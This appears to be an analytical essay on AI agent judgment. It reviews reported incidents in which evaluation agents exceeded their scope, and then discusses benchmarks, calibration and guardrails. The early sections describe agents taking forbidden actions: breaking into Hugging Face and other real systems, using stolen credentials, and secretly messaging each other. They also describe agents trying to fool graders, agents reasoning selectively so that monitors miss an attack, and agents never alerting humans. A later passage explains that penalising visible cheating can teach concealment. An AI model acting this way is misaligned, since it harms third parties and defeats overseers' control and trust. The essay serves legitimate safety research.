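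### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain hidden text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, where they took control of servers and obtained some private data.

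Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out how to reconstruct the hidden text without using the flaw. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the text, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it.

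METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. The two motives overlapped. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts.

The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained the text, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had. Had they predicted this, they would have lost their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. But they would also have cheated successfully, leaving OpenAI with false scores and perhaps no sign that anything had gone wrong.

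Better foresight of the harm would probably have changed less, because many agents already knew they had gone beyond their task. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that paused because it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". A different agent then posted permission to proceed, with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent continued as if the permission were valid.

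Some agents did hold back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent complied. These agents could foresee an objection and act on it, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, it found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

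OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this. In a test built after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Such a large change without retraining suggests that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed to behave better.

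The planned changes to training mostly concern restraint. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training environments that teach agents to distrust instructions from anyone without the authority to give them. Neither change requires an agent to predict more about the world, though it does have to judge whether its task is impossible.

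### When Claude decided that a real attack was simulated

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left internet access open.

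One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had to break into a made-up company. It planned to publish a malicious software package in a public registry for the company's staff to install. It recognised that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the registry was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the certificates that secured its connections and the computers' clocks showed 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One of them, a security company's scanner, exposed credentials that Claude used to get into that company's database.

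Anthropic at first considered the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On that view, Claude understood what the action would do in the real world but was wrong about where it was, and better evidence should have stopped it. After a longer investigation, Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

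The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent. It could recognise the real internet but rarely did so after committing to a plan.

They also reran the model from points in the record after editing what it had just seen. When they strengthened the signs that the target was real just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns, as often as before, which is another example of the prediction-to-action gap.

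The model's behaviour clearly changed only when the results included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. It then never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. An agent that gave proper weight to harm would have held back without being certain that the systems were real. If attacking real systems is 100 times worse than failing an exercise, a 5 per cent chance that the systems are real makes the expected harm five times as large as the benefit of success.

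In one exchange, Claude did put the chance at 5 per cent. When the investigators asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2 per cent or less. It backed away from its admission in a similar way in 56 per cent of the cases where it had admitted some risk, and stopped or reduced what it was doing in 7 per cent. A model that adjusts its forecasts to fit its plans like this might use better prediction only to argue that those plans are harmless.

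A reminder about which systems were in scope worked much better, but its effect faded. The model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but stopped in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The other Claude models failed in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that this was part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked much less often in reruns that contained hints that nobody had authorised the attack. It had lacked a fact about permission and had not checked.
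- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, which is what people who put their hope in foresight would expect. But the model continued the attack in most reruns, so the good ending may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in a fourth incident that Anthropic found later, broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth, but a way to stop might have helped more than a better forecast.

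Biased reasoning can also cause a safeguard to fail. Anthropic ran the records of the first three incidents through monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. A predictive guardrail that relies on the agent's account of its situation could fail in the same way.

### Whether narrow goals are reassuring

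None of these agents appears to have had a goal beyond its test. Anthropic stresses that its models kept working on their assigned exercise, did not coordinate and did not try to hide what they had done. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain more than the models, because a single outside partner had built all the tests involved. Some people found the Hugging Face agents less frightening because the agents were trying to pass a test and had no long-term agenda. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators gives a personal view, calling the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

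Other safety researchers agree that the goals were narrow but find this less reassuring. They describe such agents as score-seeking, meaning that an agent tries to get a high score from whatever grades its current work, regardless of its instructions or other consequences. They consider this less dangerous than scheming, in which an AI hides its aims throughout training to serve a long-term plan. A score-seeking agent has little reason to sabotage future safety research and may not care who discovers its cheating once it has its score, so people are likely to get more warnings.

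They worry that as these agents become more capable, the most reliable way to secure a high score might eventually be to take control from the people who could lower it. The Hugging Face agents had already broken through real companies' defences for the sake of a test result. Relying on such agents for safety research also poses a less direct danger, because work that only looks sound can score as well as sound work.

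The step from breaking into a company to taking control of society is very large, and an agent that is scored this week may gain nothing from power that takes a year to acquire. The agent would also need enough strategic awareness to predict that power would protect its score. Better foresight therefore makes this kind of agent more dangerous, as it did for agent B and the locked database.

The behaviour at Hugging Face does not fit the description perfectly, because some agents gave up their own chance of a high score to run experiments for the group. One agreed to end its run early, with a very large budget left, because its own prospects were already poor and the others would learn something. OpenAI suggests that the agents' unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents legitimately work together. Such cooperation could weaken safeguards that use one copy of a model to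 watch another. A copy that cares only about its own score might report misconduct if reporting earned a reward, but a copy that wants to help its peers might not.

The attack was partly an extension of habits the agents already had. According to evidence OpenAI published in August, agents had been leaving messages for one another and gaining access to the internet during training since May. The incident is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that agents will adopt strategies quite unlike anything training has rewarded. If they did, an attempt at takeover would be more plausible.

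Penalising the misconduct that people can see is the obvious remedy, but it could teach a model to hide its misconduct. Suppose a model cheats on 10 per cent of its tasks and graders detect four in five cases, so the measured rate is 8 per cent. If training removes only the cheating that graders detect, the true rate falls to 2 per cent. If the model instead learns to cheat in ways that graders miss, the true rate could stay at 10 per cent. The measured rate is zero in both cases. A model that predicts well what graders notice would more easily find ways to cheat that they miss.

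Anthropic's experience gives some reason to think training can do better than this. Biased reasoning has generally declined across the company's released models, and adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a test the company had kept separate. But that test, too, can measure only the bias its graders recognise.

### Tests that models recognise and reasons that models give

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. Whenever the newer models took such an action, they had first stated that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore cannot show whether they would hold back on a real system or wrongly conclude that it was simulated too.

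A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. It may behave worse if it behaved well in the test because it knew it was being tested, or better if it behaved badly because it thought nothing was real. Evaluators cannot rule out either possibility from the test score alone, and a model that is better at understanding its situation will probably recognise more tests.

Incidents avoid part of this difficulty because the systems and the damage were real. But there are few incidents, and their settings were unusual. The models were running without the safeguards that protect released products and had been told to attack something. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, it found no case as serious as the four it already knew about. At Hugging Face, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for several hours joined the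 attack. Those agents had already strayed from their instructions, and METR did not study the many thousands that never reached the board.

An agent's written reasoning also does not reliably show why it acted. Anthropic says the claims it made in July about Claude's beliefs, which it based on what Claude wrote, were too strong. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise. METR had too many records to read by hand, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model which ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied.

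Investigators can rely less on what a model says about itself by editing a record and rerunning the model. They can add the forecast or the fact about permission that the agent seemed to lack, then see whether it stops. However, each rerun starts from a record that already contains the agent's earlier misconduct, and the model may continue simply because it has already begun. Even so, a rerun can show that an agent kept going after it had the relevant information, which its original reasoning may never have mentioned.

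## How to tell whether work on judgment is safety research or capability research

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that reward an agent for stopping safely or asking for clarification. Another developer might respond to such an attack by training its agents to forecast better, and both could call the result safety research on judgment. The label matters because funders set money aside for safety research and companies cite it as evidence of responsibility. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. This can happen without bad faith, since a paper can pass for safety research because a safety team wrote it.

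Ren and colleagues also reviewed the usual arguments for and against several areas of safety research. They concluded that these arguments are a poor guide to which safety tests merely track general ability, so they measured how closely the tests track it.

### A score for general ability

Their method has four steps:

1. Put the scores of many models on many capability tests into a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. For the main results they used 26 chat models and 12 tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
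2. Rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that makes the weighted total of the scores vary as much as possible from model to model. Model i's general-ability score is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
4. Give the same models a safety test, scored so that higher means safer, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. The result is the safety test's capabilities correlation.

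A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models. For n models with no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent.

The first principal component accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance in the chat models' capability scores, so a single number describes most of the differences between them. For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40 per cent as low.

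| Test (chat models, 2024) | What it measures | Capabilities correlation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI, utility score | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Power-seeking in the same games | −46.1 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8 |

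A negative figure means that more capable models behaved worse. Among these models, the more capable ones tended to know more about right and wrong but not to behave better. ETHICS scores also correlated at 81.6 per cent with the computing power used in training, so a developer could probably raise them just by training a bigger model. The MACHIAVELLI result is weaker than it looks, because the models' scores on that test differed little and a rank correlation ignores how large the differences are.

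None of the safety tests measured whether an agent foresees the side effects of its actions, but some of the capability tests measure something close to it. In COPA, a model chooses which of two events is the more plausible cause or result of a third. In HellaSwag, it chooses what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene. These tests count toward the general-ability score, so a model that gets better at predicting consequences in them gets a higher score.

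These models are now old, but later studies have repeated parts of the analysis. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for 53 models on 56 tests. Tests of ethics still ranked models much as capability tests did. Scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated strongly but negatively with capability. The overall findings held for models released before and after October 2024. However, two tests tended to agree more when both used a language model as the judge than when both were meant to measure the same thing, so some of these correlations reflect how researchers score the tests. The study also excluded tasks longer than a single exchange, which make up most of what agents do.

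Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two knowledge exams. More capable models completed more retail service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Across a larger set of 40 models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16. It is therefore unclear whether more capable agents generally behave worse in this way, but there is little sign that capability alone makes them behave better.

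One of the tests, R-Judge, comes close to measuring foresight of harm. A model reads the record of an agent's work and judges whether the agent did anything unsafe. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated with scores on the two exams at +0.71 and +0.49. After adjustment for ability, it had almost no correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks (+0.04). That fits the prediction-to-action gap, although a sample of 20 models could easily miss a moderate link.

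R-Judge also shows how a project could appear to improve a model's judgment by making it too quick to label records unsafe. The test's official score gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, more than 5 of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

Safety is also not a single quantity that a project can raise. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety tests and found that one underlying factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation between models. Truthfulness had almost no relation to how strictly a model refused requests.

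### Accuracy and calibration

Forecasters usually measure their skill with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Ren and colleagues computed Brier scores from chat models' confidence in their answers to exam questions. Models that answered more questions correctly almost always had better scores, with a correlation of 95.5 per cent.

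They also measured calibration error, which is low if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be right. Calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent with accuracy.

The difference arises because the Brier score combines two things. Take all the cases in which a forecaster states the probability c, and let p be the share of them in which the event happens. The average squared error in these cases is

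p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right, (p − c)², measures calibration. The second, p(1 − p), is called refinement. It is small when the forecaster has sorted events into groups whose events nearly always happen and groups whose events almost never do, which requires knowledge of the subject. The Brier score is the average of their sum over all the forecasts.

Suppose three forecasters predict whether deleting various folders will break something, and half of the deletions would.

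| Forecaster | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 10% or 90%, and those are the true rates | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sorts the folders equally well, but says 1% or 99% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

Overconfidence barely changes the Brier score here, while knowledge of the folders changes it a lot, which is why forecasting accuracy tracks general ability. But overconfidence can determine what an agent does. Suppose an agent deletes a folder whenever it puts the chance of damage below 5 per cent, and otherwise asks. With the calibrated forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent, it asks every time. With the overconfident forecasts, it deletes half of the folders without asking, and one in ten of those deletions breaks something.

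An engineer with a record of past forecasts could fix the overconfidence without any new knowledge of folders, by replacing every 1 per cent with 10 and every 99 with 90. Researchers may therefore be able to improve an agent's awareness of its own uncertainty without making it much better at predicting what will happen. Ordinary development does not reliably provide this awareness, since Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in the base models they were built from.

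This evidence comes from exam questions, and models may be less aware of their uncertainty about the results of their own actions. Calibration can also help an agent pursue harmful objectives. Agent B bypassed a database lock whenever it expected to escape detection. Better calibration would make it do this less often if it had been underestimating the chance of detection, but more often if it had been overestimating it.

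### What a correlation across models cannot show

A correlation across models compares systems that differ in size, age, data and developer, whereas a research project changes one system in a particular way. So training a model in ethics is not necessarily capability research just because ETHICS scores correlate with ability, and work on calibration is not necessarily harmless just because calibration error does not.

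Suppose three developers make weak, average and strong models, and those with more capable models also train them more to avoid side effects. Capability and avoidance of side effects will then correlate strongly across the three developers' models. Yet improving either one in a single model might do nothing to improve the other.

A low correlation can be just as misleading. If greater capability improves calibration but the training that turns a model into a chatbot damages it, the two effects could cancel out across models. The correlation would then be low, even though a method that improved one model's calibration might also make that model more capable.

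Wang and colleagues found signs that the developer matters to a model's safety. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation between ability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged −0.14. Models of similar ability from different organisations had quite different safety scores. The study also shows how unstable results from small samples are. The correlation between scores on two of the safety tests was −0.64 in an early sample of seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 with 18 models. Wang and colleagues say that none of their results on ability and safety is causal.

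Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may fairly compare calibration methods on one fixed model. They doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons, because once a safety score becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise it by making their models more capable. A capabilities correlation therefore shows how easily someone could use a test to pass off general progress as safety. To find out what a particular method does, researchers have to apply it to a model and compare the result with a copy given the same amount of ordinary training.

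### Improving safety without adding capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes that researchers judge a project by measuring how much their method improves a safety goal and how much it improves general capability. It recommends that projects improve the balance between the two, and that cautious researchers aim for almost no gain in capability.

Their main example is anomaly detection, or noticing unusual inputs. More accurate ordinary image classifiers also detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection with hardly any effect on accuracy. A project can therefore meet the criterion even if its safety metric correlates with ability.

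Hendrycks and Mazeika use foresight as an example of something that can improve both capability and safety. A better world model makes an agent more capable in general, but can also make it less likely to cause unintended consequences. Planning further ahead lets an agent reach harder goals, but could also make it more careful about irreversible actions.

A critic can object that the cautious version would rule out work that prevents far more harm than it causes. In the earlier example of the locked database, perfect foresight stopped agents like A from damaging data and enabled agents like B to do so. If one agent in a hundred resembles B, perfect foresight cuts the share of cases with damage from 49.5 to 0.5 per cent. That is a net benefit unless B's damage is at least 99 times as bad as A's. The cautious version would still rule this work out, because both kinds of agent also become better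 at achieving their goals.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that they don't consider capability gains bad in themselves. They argue that these gains have mixed effects on safety, that many other people already pursue them, and that safety researchers can choose from many neglected problems where the benefit is clearer. This is a good answer for a researcher deciding what to work on, but it is less useful to an engineer whose agents are deleting customers' files today and who could install a better forecaster.

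The criterion also depends on how researchers measure capability. Teaching an agent to predict what auditors notice might not change its scores on ordinary exams. For work on judgment, the measurements should therefore include strategic capability, especially the ability to deceive people.

### Understanding ahead of building

Lukas Finnveden takes a more favourable view of some capability gains. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Finnveden argues for improving the skills AI uses to understand the world, such as forecasting, policy development and philosophy, faster than the skills it uses to build new technology, such as coding, AI research and biological engineering. New technologies could cause accidents or help people make weapons, and better understanding might help society avoid both.

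This requires that judgment can advance separately from the ability to build technology, and Finnveden gives four reasons to think it can. People who build technology usually have clearer feedback on what works and more precise mathematical models, and can divide their work into specialised parts. Their questions are also less political. Someone forecasting a diplomatic crisis has to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. Methods that help with one kind of work may therefore help less with the other.

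Skill at forecasting and geopolitical strategy is close to the strategic awareness that a power-seeking agent needs. An AI that was excellent at coding but did not understand how governments respond to threats would lack that awareness.

Finnveden's answer is to pursue a separate goal of increasing the knowledge that developers can use for their own ends relative to the knowledge that only the AI can use. An AI trained to predict the stock market might learn many things about the world while its developers see only the predicted prices. If developers can draw out and check what an AI knows, it is less able to surprise them. Developers could also have testers try to make an AI's forecasts subtly misleading and see whether people who rely on its advice notice.

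This reply makes sense, but it implies that most of the safety benefit comes from better ways of extracting and checking forecasts rather than from better forecasting. Researchers will also struggle to measure progress, because they would have to know what an AI knows but hasn't revealed. Finnveden suspects that putting understanding ahead of building is good, but is not confident.

### Knowing one's limits

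Johnson and colleagues, in *Imagining and building wise machines*, give a reason to want AI agents to know how far to trust their own judgment, even if this makes them more useful. Such an agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation, lower its confidence and look for more information, which makes it more robust in new environments. Well-calibrated confidence also helps it concentrate on the most likely risks and notice when a mistake would be dangerous.

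The paper suggests that a system could pause whenever its confidence falls below a calibrated threshold, then reconsider or ask for outside verification. The system could also have a bias towards inaction, so that it does not take an action that risks harm by any one of several human standards, even if those standards conflict. An agent could have either calibration or this bias without the other, because calibration is a kind of knowledge and a bias towards inaction is a disposition.

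Seth Herd's objection that wisdom serves whatever values an AI has is hard to escape. A saboteur that knows when its plan is shaky makes fewer mistakes, and one that considers other people's perspectives tells better lies. Johnson and colleagues list the possible misuse of wise AI as an open question, and they offer several reasons for optimism:

- People who reason wisely tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good. But the paper also suggests that such concern may pay off for people because they deal with the same partners repeatedly and have reputations to protect. An agent that runs for one afternoon has less reason of that kind to behave well.
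- AI will remain a collaborative tool under human direction, at least in the medium term. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this reply, because hundreds of agents took part in it without any human direction.
- Developers are already increasing capability at great speed, so the alternative to wise AI is equally powerful AI without the wisdom. This is the best of the replies, but it relies on a claim about what developers will do anyway.

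### If foresight is coming anyway

Suppose a project gives agents a kind of foresight six months earlier than ordinary development would have. Each month, the foresight prevents 100 accidents and helps harmful agents carry out two successful attacks. Over the six months, the project prevents 600 accidents and causes 12 attacks. If ordinary development would have produced the same foresight only a week later, the project prevents about 23 accidents and causes less than one attack on average.

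The counterfactual argument therefore reduces the benefit and the danger by the same proportion. Someone who thinks foresight does more harm than good cannot justify working on it by saying that it is inevitable. They can claim at most that the work does little harm. The ratio of benefit to danger does change if protections improve in the meantime, because foresight is more dangerous if it arrives before people can reliably monitor the agents that use it.

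Ren and colleagues argue that a safety property that closely tracks capability will probably improve as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that will persist. Finnveden likewise worries that larger computing budgets and commercial investment will overtake much of the work on forecasting.

Recent results in AI forecasting suggest how quickly this can happen. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals:

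| Season | AI team's score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is statistically a tie, and the AI team almost closed a large deficit within about a year. Its progress was not steady, as it did worse in early 2025 than in 2024, and professionals still held the top four individual places in summer 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won a separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time in 2026.

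Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems made by startups, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. On that estimate, specialised work on ordinary forecasting gains roughly half a year. A safety project in the same field probably gains less, because the startups would do similar work anyway.

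These contests mostly involve predicting what will happen, such as who will win an election. An agent choosing an action needs to predict what will happen *if* it takes that action. Alexander lists these conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are harder to learn from experience because we see the outcome of only the option taken. If an official cancels a policy, nobody finds out what it would have done. The effects of software commands are easier to learn because developers can copy a server and try a command on the copy. Ordinary development may therefore bring foresight about commands sooner than foresight about people.

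Even in software, companies' own work may not produce all the foresight that safety needs, since Shrivastava and colleagues found that agents can get much better at their tasks without getting much better at prediction. Companies also have less reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, or accidents so rare that few customers experience one.

### Four projects compared

The criteria give different results for four projects that someone might call work on judgment. The entries below are estimates from the evidence so far, and nobody has measured all four projects in the same way.

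| Project | Safer without being more capable? | Can developers, not the agent, direct the knowledge? | Does the agent become more aware of its limits? | Does it add to what developers would do anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve general forecasting | Probably not | Yes, if only people can query the forecaster | Only if calibration improves | Little |
| Teach an agent to predict its side effects | Partly | Mostly not | Somewhat | Yes, for rare harms and harms to outsiders |
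| Build a separate guardrail model | Mostly, if the agent gets only a verdict | Yes | No | Probably |
| Train an agent to give weight to harms it already foresees | Yes, if it does not merely refuse more | Yes, if the training works | Not necessarily | Probably |

**General forecasting** is where the criteria differ most. Finnveden counts it as understanding and wants more of it, but it does poorly on Hendrycks and Mazeika's test because forecasting skill correlates so closely with general ability. Who has access also matters a great deal. A forecaster that helps a government decide whether to approve a new AI system gives people knowledge and lets them decide how to use it. If agents can consult the same forecaster, they can use it to plan. Progress is fast enough that similar forecasters will probably be widely available within months, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of building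 one.

Research on **predicting side effects** has a safety purpose, but it also gives the agent new knowledge. Training agents to predict the effects of their actions usually made them better at ordinary tasks, so such a project would probably fail the cautious version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. Researchers could reduce the gain in capability by concentrating on effects that don't matter to the task, such as effects on other teams that use a folder, though a saboteur would still find that information useful. The case for calling this work safety research is strongest for rare and irreversible losses, because commercial training gives agents few chances to learn about them.

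Whether work on **a separate guardrail** counts as safety or capability research depends largely on what the guardrail sends the agent. SafePred returns a written forecast, which helped the agent complete more tasks as well as follow its policies. A company would welcome this, but it makes the guardrail a planning aid too. A guardrail that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" gives the agent less information, although the agent could still learn what gets through by trying different actions. Ordinary development may neglect guardrails because they slow agents down and use much more computation, so research could contribute a good deal by reducing the time and computation they need.

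**Giving weight to foreseen harms** has the strongest overall case for counting as safety research. It teaches an agent nothing new about the world, and the negative correlations for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI suggest that greater ability did not produce this kind of restraint, at least among the models of 2024. Developers already do some of this work, as OpenAI's new graders show, but they have most reason to do it where misconduct would embarrass them or harm their customers.

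This kind of training can also damage foresight. An agent trained to treat a harm as very serious should stop even when the harm is unlikely, but it could instead lower its estimate of the likelihood and carry on, much as Claude Mythos 5 did. If graders reward an agent only for its final action and for admitting no risk, they may teach it to forecast less harm instead of caring more about harm. Researchers would have to check how well calibrated the agent's harm forecasts are before and after training, in cases where they know what the action would have done.
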